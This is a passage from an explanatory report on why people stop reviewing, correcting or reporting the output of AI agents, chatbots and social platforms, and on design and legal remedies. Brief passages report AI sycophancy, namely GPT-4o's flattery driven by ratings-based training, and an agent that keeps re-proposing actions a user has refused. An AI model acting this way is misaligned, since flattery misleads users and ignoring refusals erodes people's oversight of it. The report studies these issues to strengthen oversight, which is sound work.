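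Any estimate of how much trust, convenience and fatigue each contributed to approvals would be a guess, because neither Anthropic's logs nor its experiment recorded people's reasons for approving. The reasons also overlap, since a user who is tired of prompts has a motive to decide that the agent can be trusted.

Powerlessness could still lead some users to turn off approval prompts. If an agent keeps proposing an action that a user has already refused, her refusals have no lasting effect on what it tries to do, and after enough repetitions she may turn off the prompts in frustration. Anthropic could check whether users who had to refuse the same kind of action repeatedly switched to auto-approval sooner than users whose agents stopped proposing it. If they did, the cause would be the agent's failure to learn from refusals, and reducing the number of prompts would not fix that.

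The conclusion also applies mainly to people who can actually refuse. It is much less secure for an official who has to sign automated decisions but would be reprimanded for changing them. None of these studies compares people who have power over the outcome with people who do the same job without it. The findings also do not carry over easily to chatbots, where users are not usually asked for separate approval and a wrong answer about medicine or law is much harder to test than a program. Anthropic expects the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower, or to take a different form, where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

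## Surveys and interviews on why people do or do not speak up

Logs and appeal counts record what people did about a problem but not why. When researchers ask people why they don't speak up, they often answer that it would change nothing. This was the most common answer in group discussions but not in surveys. Most of the evidence concerns young people who see harmful posts or videos on social media.

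### Reporting harmful content

In 2022 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published survey results for people aged 13 to 24. According to Research Live's *One in six young people flag harmful content online*, 67% had come across potentially harmful content, but only 17% reported it when they saw it. As reasons for not reporting, 29% said they saw no need to do anything, 21% thought it would make no difference, and 12% did not know what to do or whom to tell.

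These figures put a rough limit on how much reporting could increase if people were persuaded that it works. Out of 1,000 young people who see harmful content, about 170 would report it. If 21% of the other 830 stay silent because they expect no result, persuading all 174 of them would double the reporting rate to about 34%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since some of the 174 might have other reasons for staying silent too.

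*Understanding & improving how children report online harm* (2025), by the British online safety non-profit Internet Matters, describes a survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17. Of these, 71% had experienced harm online, and 36% of those had reported it to the platform. About four in ten of all the children agreed that platforms don't respond to reports or take too long, 35% thought reporting took too many steps, and 31% did not understand the categories. But the researchers put these statements to everyone, including children who had reported something, so the answers show what children think of reporting and not necessarily what stops them.

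Fear also seems to affect whether people report problems. Among children bullied online, 55% of those bullied by strangers had reported it, compared with 31% of those bullied by people they knew. In a discussion with five teenagers, worries about anonymity centred on people they knew offline, such as someone at school. A platform that acted on every report would not ease that worry, and might make it worse. The difference in reporting could also arise because a child who knows the bully can tell a teacher instead.

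The most recent figures come from Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), which compares surveys from before and after new duties to protect children came into force in the UK on 25 July 2025. Among 11- to 17-year-olds who had recently seen harmful content, 12% reported it to the service in late 2025, much the same as in the spring. The most common response was to ignore it or scroll past (47%). The most common reason children gave for not reporting the content was that they didn't know how (27%).

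Ofcom's 12% and Internet Matters' 36% may be more consistent than they look, because Ofcom asked about one particular piece of content, while Internet Matters asked whether children had ever reported the kinds of harm they had experienced. A child who reports 12% of the harmful things she sees has about a 32% chance of having reported at least one after seeing three, and 40% after four.

The two organisations also seem to disagree about whether children know how to report. Internet Matters concluded that ignorance isn't the main obstacle, because most children knew how to block or report. Similarly, 87% in Ofcom's survey had heard of reporting tools. But a child can know that a report button exists without being able to find it in a particular app. Internet Matters itself found that only 67% of the children who used Instagram knew how to report something there, which is consistent with Ofcom's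 27%.

### More replies and possibly fewer removals

Ofcom also asked the children who had reported something what happened next. The Lisbon Council, a think tank in Brussels, published the figures behind Ofcom's chart in *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds* (2026). Children could choose several outcomes, and the table shows five of the ten.

| What children said happened | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
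|---|---|---|
| The service said it would look into the report | 13% | 27% |
| The service took the content down | 41% | 27% |
| Nothing had happened yet | 26% | 14% |
| The service left the content online | 11% | 10% |
| Didn't know or couldn't remember | 7% | 15% |

The Lisbon Council calls this a "communication-action paradox", in which platforms communicate better but remove less content. Ofcom's own text confirms the rise from 13% to 27% and the later removal figure of 27%, but does not mention the 41% figure or discuss a fall in removals.

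Removals may have fallen, but the evidence is weak. Only 116 children in the first survey and 119 in the second had reported anything, which gives the 14-point drop a margin of error of about 12 points, so the real drop could be anywhere from 2 to 26 points. With ten outcomes to compare, one difference of this size could easily be chance. Children can mention a removal only if they know about it, and the share who didn't know what had happened roughly doubled. Some services may still have been looking into the reports when Ofcom asked.

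Reporting did not increase as replies became more common, but this is weak evidence about whether acknowledging reports encourages people to report, because replies still reach few children. If 12% of children who see harmful content report it and 27% of those hear that the service will investigate, the reply reaches about 3% of the children who saw something harmful. In the spring it reached between 1% and 2%. Even if a reply persuaded all of those children to report again, the overall rate would barely change.

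Children who do report are mostly satisfied. In Internet Matters' survey, 66% were happy with the outcome, although 28% said they had never received an update. In Ofcom's later survey, 62% were happy with how the service had handled the report. As with insurance appeals, the people who act are not typical, so these figures do not show that the majority who don't report are too pessimistic. Children may report only what they expect a platform to remove, and those whose first reports failed may have stopped reporting, so surveys about recent reports would mostly reach the more satisfied ones.

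### What teenagers say in discussion

Teenagers expressed much stronger doubt that reporting works when they discussed it. For Ofcom's *Children's Attitudes to Reporting Content Online* (2024), the polling company YouGov held eight text-based discussions with about 80 teenagers aged 13 to 17, some of whom had reported content. They said that doubt that the platform would act deterred them most. Many had become less willing to report after a bad experience, and the older teenagers were more sceptical than the younger ones.

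Some participants said they would probably stop reporting if a service told them that the content broke no rules. This is a problem for platforms that hope to win people back by replying promptly, because answering honestly will often mean rejecting the report.

Participants also described burdens that a shorter form would not remove. One girl said there was so much to report that reporting it all would be "a full-time job". Another wanted to get past upsetting content quickly, and reporting it made her think about it for longer. Those who did report often wanted to protect younger or more vulnerable users.

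Group discussion may have made futility seem a more important reason for not reporting than it is. A teenager who reads three complaints about ignored reports is likely to remember one of her own, and "it's pointless" is a more respectable reason to give than "I couldn't be bothered". But the groups deliberately included people who had reported content and seen what happened afterwards, while many of the young people who answer surveys have never reported anything.

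People can also come to believe that reporting is futile because of someone else's experience. Ofcom's 2026 report quotes a 14-year-old boy whose friend had reported something on TikTok, but the same content appeared again a few days later. The boy concluded that "there's no point reporting stuff", and added that one person runs all the social media companies. That is false, but blaming something that affects every platform leaves him no reason to try reporting on any other, as Abramson and colleagues would predict. In the earlier example of ignored reports, the user's estimate fell only when her own reports failed, whereas this boy's seems to have dropped sharply because his friend's report failed.

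### Complaints about AI companions

Someone who reports a harmful video can check whether the company has taken it down. Usually only one user sees a chatbot's reply, so there is nothing to take down, and a user who reports it can't easily tell whether the company did anything. The wish to protect others may also be weaker among chatbot users, because they have to imagine the chatbot giving someone else the same answer.

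The evidence on reporting harmful experiences comes from very few people. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends, partners or confidants. A few had tried to report such experiences and said they met deflection, blame or silence.

One participant had a companion on the platform Nomi.AI that began bringing up a sexual fetish unprompted. The user contacted support, tried every fix suggested on Reddit, and deleted the companion after two or three weeks. The user said that when people raised such problems on the company's forums, the lead developer told them they must have said something to cause it, and that the company deleted negative posts. Another participant filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI and reported hearing nothing for more than a month.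 A third complained to a Replika moderator, who suggested that the participant had probably tried to get around the chatbot's restrictions.

These people complained, looked for workarounds and, in one case, made a formal legal complaint. Their behaviour resembles the extra effort that Wortman and Brehm described. Some then left, a response Hirschman called exit. One participant left Nomi.AI because its developers became confrontational with users who raised problems.

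Blaming users for a fault may do more damage than ignoring them, because it gives them a reason to doubt themselves as well as the company. Deleting complaints would instead prevent other users from seeing that they share a problem.

Leaving a companion is also harder than leaving an ordinary chatbot. Participants who were strongly attached to one platform felt its lack of accountability most. Those who were less attached were more willing to consider switching, especially if they could take their conversation history or the companion's description with them. A company therefore has less reason to worry about losing the users who depend on it most.

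Eom and colleagues write that participants who identified harms did not disengage. These participants did not give up AI companionship in general, but one left a platform and another deleted a companion. The researchers recruited on Reddit forums about AI companions, where they were unlikely to find many people who had given up on companions entirely. They accepted participants' accounts as given and did not ask the companies for their side. The interviews show that some reports went badly from the user's point of view, but not how often this happens.

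### Giving up on correcting a chatbot

Far more people correct a chatbot within a conversation than complain to its developer. The 16 people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* had many reasons for not correcting chatbots well, and their doubt that it would work was connected to the other reasons. *Feedback by Design* describes four barriers: chatbots lose track of the goal, and users find answers hard to verify, struggle to explain what is wrong, and give too little detail for the chatbot to act on.

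Several participants had a fairly clear point at which they gave up. One stopped giving feedback if the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice. Another abandoned a task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. A third said that, after learning a task took seven prompts, "I probably won't even try anymore."

This person knew that the seventh prompt would work, so the last remark does not express a futility belief, although it sounds like one. In the cost-benefit model, success was likely enough but took too much effort. A message assuring this user that feedback makes a difference would not reduce that effort, whereas a chatbot that needed only two prompts would solve the problem.

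Other participants did have evidence that correcting the chatbot was useless. One said that it apologised and then repeated the same answer. Some doubted themselves rather than the chatbot, because they knew what they wanted but couldn't put it into words. Others admitted to not making the effort, and one said they just repeated a request out of "sheer laziness".

The paper also cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which just under 4% contained feedback. Many of the others may have contained nothing to correct, so the share of errors that users responded to could be higher. If users noticed an error in one conversation in ten, and all the feedback came from those conversations, they responded to about 39% of the errors they noticed. If they noticed one in every second conversation, they responded to about 8%. Like a fall in the number of error reports, the 4% figure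 means little without a count of the errors.

Most of the experienced chatbot users in these interviews worked at large technology companies or universities, so ordinary users may find giving feedback even harder. The interviews were also about feedback to the chatbot itself, so they offer little evidence on whether people think anyone at the company reads what they send with the thumbs-down button.

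### Confidence and checking

People who don't check AI output may feel capable. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. People with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

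The first result looks like trust, justified or not, and gives no sign of resignation. The second fits the idea that people need to feel competent before they will review something properly. But both results rely on people's own accounts of how hard they thought. The survey also can't show whether the confidence or the effort came first, since someone who checks AI output carefully for a year might become more confident as a result.

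Some participants also said they could not get the AI to improve an answer, even when they saw that it was poor. This obstacle is closer to Yocco's hypothesis. If it comes up often, people may stop looking for faults they can't fix, though many of them could still rewrite the answer themselves.

Daily use may make people feel more in control. In ethnographic research with 51 people who used chatbots every day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, participants consistently linked regular use to a greater sense of agency, which often mattered more to them than doubts about accuracy. Such users might let mistakes pass because the chatbot makes them feel effective, rather than because they feel helpless. They may feel this agency over their own work and life without believing that they could change how the chatbot behaves.

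### Feeling powerless without giving up

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that more than half of American adults thought they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and that more than half wanted more control. It is unclear what this implies for oversight, because the question concerns whether organisations use AI at all. A customer who cannot stop her bank from using an algorithm may still expect to win an appeal against its decision.

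Research on privacy shows that people who feel powerless are not necessarily resigned. Christoph Lutz, Christian Pieter Hoffmann and Giulia Ranzini analysed a 2017 survey of 1,008 people in Germany to study *privacy cynicism*, an attitude of uncertainty, powerlessness, mistrust and resignation that makes protecting one's data seem futile. Grant (2021), in *Data Capitalism and the User*, reports that powerlessness was the most common part of this attitude and that resignation, the sense that protecting oneself is useless, was the least common. People who worried more about privacy also did more to protect it.

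This is consistent with the options people have. Someone who can't stop a company from collecting data can still give it a false birthday or use a different browser. They may reasonably think this is worth a minute of their time even if they feel that the company holds nearly all the power.

The survey suggests that digital resignation, the response to feeling powerless that Draper and Turow describe, is less common in Germany than the feeling itself. This doesn't refute their theory, which doesn't cover how many people respond that way. People tended to be more cynical after a threat to their privacy, but mistrust did not seem to come from experience. Those with better internet skills were less cynical but no less mistrustful, so teaching people how to protect themselves might reduce their sense of futility without increasing their trust.

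Interviews are better at capturing how people express resignation, though researchers can apply the label too widely. Eom and colleagues describe their participants as resigned about privacy and compare them with the people in Draper and Turow's work. One participant fits that description well, having decided that "that genie is out of the bottle". Another knew the risks but liked the convenience, which is closer to the informed trade that advertisers describe. A third thought nobody would ever look at one person's data, but was also one of two participants who ran AI models on their own equipment. That is a fairly laborious precaution, which suggests this person had not given up on privacy.

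### How far to believe the reasons people give

People don't always know why they stayed silent. One 17-year-old told Ofcom that he was shocked to see a video of a fatal shooting in his TikTok feed. He didn't think to report it, and added, "I'm not sure why if I'm being honest." In a questionnaire, he would have had to pick a reason or say he didn't know.

The reasons also overlap. A girl in Ofcom's discussion groups had never thought about reporting bad comments because seeing them felt normal. In the 2022 survey, she might have been among the 29% who saw no need to act. Yet the comments may feel normal partly because platforms have left so many of them up. People who no longer think about reporting, like some of Pinder and Harlos's silent employees who had stopped considering alternatives, would be unlikely to tick a box saying that a report would make no difference. The 21% who did tick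 it could therefore be too low a figure for the influence of past failures, or too high if some people were making excuses.

Stated reasons are probably most useful for ruling out single-cause explanations. If a quarter of children say they don't know how to report, neither apathy nor the platform's failure to respond can fully explain its low reporting rate. The percentages are much less reliable for predicting the effect of removing one obstacle. Hsu and colleagues' Facebook study is a reason for caution, since nearly everyone changed a setting once a researcher showed them the options.

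The larger gap is that these surveys and interviews hardly ever follow people to see what they do next. A teenager who says she will stop reporting may change her mind the next time something upsets her. Ofcom is well placed to find out, because it plans two surveys in every school year, according to its *Children’s Online Safety Tracker (COST) Wave 2*. If it went back to the same children, it could compare those whose reports led to a removal with those whose reports did not. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% in how many reported again, it would need about 95 children in each group who later saw something else they wanted to report. Each survey currently includes only about 32 children whose reports led to a removal, so this would take several years or a much larger sample. The comparison would also have to allow for how serious the content was, because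 platforms are more likely to remove the worst of it and children may be more determined to report it.

Ofcom's questionnaire already separates children who wanted to report something but didn't from those who never wanted to, so researchers can exclude children who saw no need to report. Ofcom says that 19% of 8- to 17-year-olds who wanted to report something did so on at least one service, about the same as before the new rules. Its wording leaves unclear whether this is a share of those children or of everyone surveyed. If children come to believe that reporting works, more of those who want to report should do so. The total number of reports is a poorer guide to that belief, because it would also rise if children saw more harmful content.

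## Design changes meant to keep users engaged, and how well they have been tested

A design change can get users to resume reviewing, contesting or reporting problems only if it removes the reason they stopped. Designers have proposed remedies for most of those reasons, but researchers have usually asked participants for their opinions of a remedy and seldom measured what participants did afterwards.

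### What users can do today

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features, mostly popular ones such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Eight gave users no way to comment on what the AI produced. Most of the others did not explain what would happen to a comment, who would read it, or whether it would change anything for the sender. Some asked for feedback on their website but not in their phone app.

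Users can also misunderstand what the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are for. The researchers asked 13 eBay users to try a prototype feedback tool and imagine that an AI feature had gone wrong. They readily chose thumbs-down for an unhelpful answer. When the problem seemed more serious, some at first looked for another way to report it because they took the buttons for a simple vote. A company that counts only thumbs ratings might therefore undercount its most serious failures.

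Users' ratings can change how a model behaves. OpenAI reported that one cause of GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 was a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though probably few users meant to make the model flatter people. More feedback does not always improve oversight, since people may reward an answer because it is pleasant.

eBay funded this research and employs two of its authors, and the company plans to use a version of the prototype. The example screenshots date from March 2025, so some of the products have probably changed since.

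### Making corrections last

The obvious remedy for the employee whose price override keeps disappearing is for the system to save it. This gives him actual control, and if he sees the new price in the next similar case, he has reason to believe that control is real. The case for this remedy still rests mostly on theory, because the experiments on correcting AI systems did not measure how long people kept making corrections.

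A system that keeps users' corrections can also keep their mistakes. Google PAIR recommends letting users change or erase their earlier feedback and reset the system to its original state. That works for one person's music recommendations, but it is harder when several people share a system. One employee may raise a price that another lowers, and at least one of them will then see their correction disappear. Somebody has to decide which price is right and explain the decision to anyone whose correction was rejected.

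A system can also use a correction without the user being able to tell. The guide warns that each piece of feedback will probably affect a model less than the one before, and that improvements may be too subtle for users to notice. Developers who want users to keep giving feedback therefore have to show them what changed.

### Telling people what happened to their reports

Google PAIR's guide offers five replies that a running app might give to feedback. The vaguest is "Thanks for your feedback", which doesn't mention any effect. A more specific one tells the runner that her next recommended route won't include hills, which she can check. Google PAIR says people who learn how their feedback will benefit them are more likely to give it again, but cites no test of this.

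Hospitals have more experience with this problem because they rely on staff to report accidents and near misses. In a 2006 survey of Australian hospitals by Susan Evans and colleagues, lack of feedback was the most common barrier to reporting, identified by more than half of both doctors and nurses. The same group later gave ten hospital units a package of training, easier ways to report, and more feedback on what happened to reports. Reporting rose in these units compared with ten that did not receive the package. However, the researchers did not assign the units at random, and because they introduced all three changes together, it is unclear how much of the rise was due to feedback.

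Fredrik Sjoberg, Jonathan Mellon and Tiago Peixoto studied FixMyStreet, a British website where people tell their council about potholes and broken street lights. They found in 2017 that people whose first report was successful were 57% more likely to submit a second than people whose first report was unsuccessful. Ryan Buell, Ethan Porter and Michael Norton studied an app for similar requests in Boston and found that residents who received photographs of city workers dealing with their request submitted 60% more requests over the next 13 months.

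Neither study was a randomised experiment, so something else may explain part of the difference. For example, a council that mends potholes promptly may also serve residents who are more inclined to report them. The results still fit the idea that people continue reporting when they can see that it works, and they concern what people did rather than what they said they would do. The photographs are the more useful model for AI companies, because a chatbot user can't see that the developer has fixed a fault unless someone shows her, whereas a resident can see a mended pothole in the street.

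Telling users the outcome of their reports also means telling many of them that nothing will change. Whether this discourages them depends on what they would otherwise have assumed. Suppose 100 people each report a problem for the first time, believing that a report has a 1/2 chance of success, and the company acts on 30 of the reports. In the earlier model of ignored reports, one success raises a user's estimate to 2/3 and one failure lowers it to 1/3.

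| What the company does | How users interpret it | Average estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Silence means failure | 33% |
| Says nothing | Silence means nothing either way | 50% |
| Tells everyone the outcome | 30 succeeded, 70 failed | 43% |

Honest replies therefore help with users who already assume that silence means failure, such as Yocco's employees, but they may discourage new users who have not yet formed a view. Only acknowledging a report is less likely to discourage users, but it also does less to encourage reporting. In the UK, Ofcom's surveys found that more children were told a service would look into their report, but no more children were reporting than before.

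A company might also publish the effect of its users' reports, for example by announcing that 400 reports of wrong drug doses had led to a fix. This addresses the belief that one report won't matter. It could backfire if readers conclude that 400 people are already dealing with the problem. In field experiments that Kimberly Ling and colleagues published in 2005, members of the film-rating site MovieLens contributed more after a reminder that their contributions were unique. A notice describing which reports are still missing, such as those from people who use the chatbot in Welsh, may therefore work better than a large total.

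### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

The most detailed study of these remedies in AI oversight is *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), which lasted three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course supervised an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

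For most of that time, the tutors' comments did not change the assistant. As a sensible precaution, the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before exposing students to any changes based on them.

In the first workshop, the tutors described the work as repetitive and said it had little to do with helping students, which was what they valued about tutoring. They also disagreed about what the assistant was supposed to do. They worried most about whether their comments had any effect, and one said tutors "don't know whether it helps".

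In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by length and similar criteria | Seven of the eight valued it, and the work became more interesting |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | They valued it but wanted comments more often |
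| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | They said little about it, though one used it to discuss cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors send a student a message, with no reply possible | Some used it to intervene directly, and one used it to send corrections meant for the AI |
| Change in the AI | Revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments | It made the purpose clearer, but they wanted continuous changes |

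The revised instructions mainly told the assistant to explain less of the background and give away less in its hints. Afterwards, seven of the eight tutors rated their mastery of the task higher than before, and the eighth tutor's rating didn't change. Mastery included understanding the AI, their own role and how well they were doing. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because only one tutor's rating had risen between weeks 5 and 9.

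Although the tutors liked sharing conversations, all but one rated the work as only as sociable as before or less so. The researchers suspect that the new features made the tutors notice how little contact they had. The tutors also rated their workload as somewhat less tolerable, perhaps because the end of term was busy.

Most importantly, the tutors still doubted that their reviews would have an impact. Seven raised this doubt in the first workshop and all eight in the second. One asked whether anyone would value their reviews and use them to improve the assistant. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for a missing connection between what overseers do and how the system behaves.

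This conclusion is reasonable because the tutors' doubt was largely accurate. The study also shows why it matters which kind of control researchers ask about. The tutors rated their autonomy highly throughout because they could choose when and how to review, even though they had very little control over the assistant.

The disagreement about the assistant's goal is a separate problem. One tutor noticed a fault in one conversation and the opposite fault in another. If some tutors want fuller hints and others want shorter ones, the developer cannot act on all their comments, however good the interface is. Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching team or the developer must choose a standard and take responsibility for it.

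The results come from eight tutors who used the new interface for only about three weeks. The study introduced all six changes at once and had no comparison group. Tutors had to review five conversations a week, so the study can't show whether they would have stopped if allowed to. They found the work clearly more interesting, but the study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught, so this greater interest may not have improved their oversight.

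### Settings and filters

Adjustable settings help people who know what they want but cannot get it. Many experiments have tested these settings, though mostly for their effect on satisfaction. A setting can reduce what the developer learns, since a user who filters out bad answers has little reason to report them.

The tutors' conversation filter carries a similar risk. If tutors choose long, interesting conversations, a wrong answer in a short, dull one will go unread. Suppose the assistant makes 20 errors in a week, 5 in long conversations and 15 in short ones. A tutor who reads only long conversations can catch at most a quarter of the errors. Choosing some conversations at random and letting tutors choose the rest would keep most of the variety and give short conversations a chance of being read.

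### Help with writing a report

Making reporting easier helps people who don't know how to report or don't think it is worth the effort. In the European Union, people who report illegal content have to explain why it is illegal, which most are poorly equipped to do. Facebook's form for Germany lists more than 20 legal provisions, including incitement to hatred and treasonous forgery.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues tested whether a language model could help people report illegal posts. They showed 450 people in Germany a feed of 12 posts and asked them to report the 2 that were illegal. A third of the participants had no help. Another third saw one suggested legal provision with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions and had to choose for themselves. Everybody with AI help received correct advice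 on one illegal post and misleading advice on the other.

| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was correct | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The arguments made people much less likely to follow bad advice. The small difference when the AI was correct could be due to chance. If both rows are taken at face value, the better design depends on how often the AI is right. With an AI that is right a proportion *x* of the time, the two designs do equally well when

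86.7*x* + 46(1 − *x*) = 82*x* + 74(1 − *x*)

which gives *x* ≈ 0.86. Below about 86%, people do better with the arguments, and above it with the single suggestion. A company would need to know how accurate its model is on real posts, which are likely to be messier than the ones in the experiment.

Two trained coders graded the reasons people wrote, and neither kind of help improved them. The main comparisons of accuracy were between the two kinds of help, so the gain over no help is less clear. When the AI suggested too broad a provision, most people in both groups also chose a severe penalty such as removing the post or suspending the account.

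In a questionnaire after the experiment, the researchers asked people who had used the AI whether they had felt in control of their decisions, whether they could easily override its suggestions, and whether they felt they were just following it. The paper doesn't report the answers, so the experiment is less informative about control than it might have been. The answers would have been useful because a single suggestion could make people feel capable while determining their decisions.

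The study also doesn't show whether easier reporting leads to more reports. Participants had to review the feed, and could earn a bonus for choosing the right provision and explaining it well. The researchers excluded people who reported harmless posts. On a real platform, users first decide whether to report at all, and Sekwenz and colleagues warn that easier reporting could bring in many more reports for staff to process. If the company doesn't hire more reviewers, replies would take longer, and a change meant to reduce effort would give users new reasons to think reporting is futile.

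### Going to an outside body

Users who distrust a company may still trust someone who can overrule it. The EU has independent dispute bodies for social media, but their decisions do not bind platforms, and users must bring cases themselves. In Medicare Advantage in the United States, an insurer that rejects a patient's first appeal must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, so even a patient too discouraged to continue gets a second review.

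Automatic referral works even for people who have given up, because it doesn't rely on changing their beliefs. But someone still has to make the first appeal, and few patients or doctors do. For AI products, a cheaper version would be to have an outside auditor examine a random sample of rejected reports and publish how many the company should have accepted. Users would then have evidence that didn't come from the company. It is unclear how many would change their behaviour as a result, because the evidence on outside bodies mostly covers how cases ended, not whether the same people complained again.

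### Remedies for fatigue

The changes above do little for a tired overseer who already believes that refusing has an effect. Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from earlier research on automation. An agent could finish a group of related steps and present them together, so that the user makes 6 careful decisions instead of 60 hasty ones. Users could write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and drop targets that reward fast approval.

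These ideas are plausible, but the paper did not test them together, and some conflict with what users want. People may dislike an interface that slows them down, even if it makes them more careful. Grouping steps is also unsuitable for actions that can't be undone, because the agent may already have deleted files before the user sees the group.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose testing overseers with planted errors and tracking whether their reviews get quicker. As they acknowledge, this is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge staff. An overseer who fears a bad score might object to correct outputs to look vigilant.

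### Raising perceived control without real control

These changes take work, so a company might be tempted to give users only the feeling of control. After using Frik and colleagues' prototype, testers became more confident that eBay would act on their feedback, because the prototype seemed tailored to AI. It was a clickable mock-up, so their confidence came from how the form looked and not from anything eBay had done with a report. The researchers also recommend assuring users that the company will take their feedback seriously. This is good advice for companies that do, but the assurance would work just as well if a company ignored the feedback.

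Some placebo controls can be defended. Eytan Adar, Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan argued in 2013 that designers sometimes deceive users for the users' own benefit. One of their examples is a 1960s American telephone exchange that put callers through to a wrong number when it failed to connect a call properly. Callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again, which was probably less annoying than an error message.

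If a slider that does nothing makes someone enjoy a feed a little more, that person benefits and the harm is small. The placebo experiments suggest that the benefit is small too, but it can still be worth having because there is almost no downside. A company might also argue that it is hiring people to read reports and needs to keep users in the habit of reporting until those people start work. This argument is somewhat convincing, because users who have stopped reporting may not start again.

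The argument is much weaker for oversight. The telephone callers blamed themselves for a fault in the exchange, so they had no reason to report it. Someone who uses a fake button to flag dangerous medical advice may believe she has warned the company, and so warn nobody else. The button would then be worse than no button, because without it she might have posted a warning or written to a regulator. A fake button also wastes people's time. If 10,000 users each spend two minutes on a report that nobody reads, they lose about 330 hours in total.

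Users who discover that a company faked its replies could withdraw further. In the earlier example, an honest announcement that the channel works again brought a user back by raising her estimate to 1/2, above the 1/5 she needs. If she then learns that the company had faked its replies, she may give its next announcement only a 1 in 5 chance of being true. Assuming that a false announcement means no chance, her estimate would be 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10, so she would stay away even if the company had fixed the channel. No experiment has measured how far trust falls after such a discovery, but one user who finds out can tell thousands of others.

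Companies usually have an honest alternative, and some people may still give feedback because they value having their say. A company can tell users that it reads a sample of comments each month and doesn't reply individually. A firm that is still hiring staff to read reports can store them and say that staff will start reading them in November. Some people would then choose not to give feedback, as they are entitled to do.

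A reasonable test of a deceptive control is whether users would act differently if they knew the truth. They probably wouldn't if they learned that a slider only shuffled jokes, but someone who learned that an abuse report had no effect would look for another way to get help. Deceptive controls may also be illegal in the EU. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from using designs that deceive users or distort their decisions. The European Commission fined X €120 million in 2025, partly because its blue checkmarks misled people.

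### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves strangely, and interpret its output. They should also be aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely.

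Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and, if they think it presents a risk, suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then, someone who uses a chatbot at home will not count as an overseer under Article 26, and most chatbots and coding agents will not be high-risk.

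The two articles address several reasons for poor oversight. Training helps people who doubt their competence, and the requirement for authority would rule out bans on overrides like those in some of Poland's job centres. But the Act can't make people use the power it gives them to intervene. In Anthropic's test, most testers approved a dangerous command they could have refused. A stop button would not have reassured the statistics tutors, because they wanted to improve the assistant, not switch it off.

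Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or requires organisations to tell overseers what happened to their corrections. An employer could provide the training, the authority and the stop button and still have staff who approve everything. But Article 14 does say that oversight must be effective, and a regulator could reasonably ask an employer to prove this by having experts check past decisions or by planting errors to see whether staff catch them.
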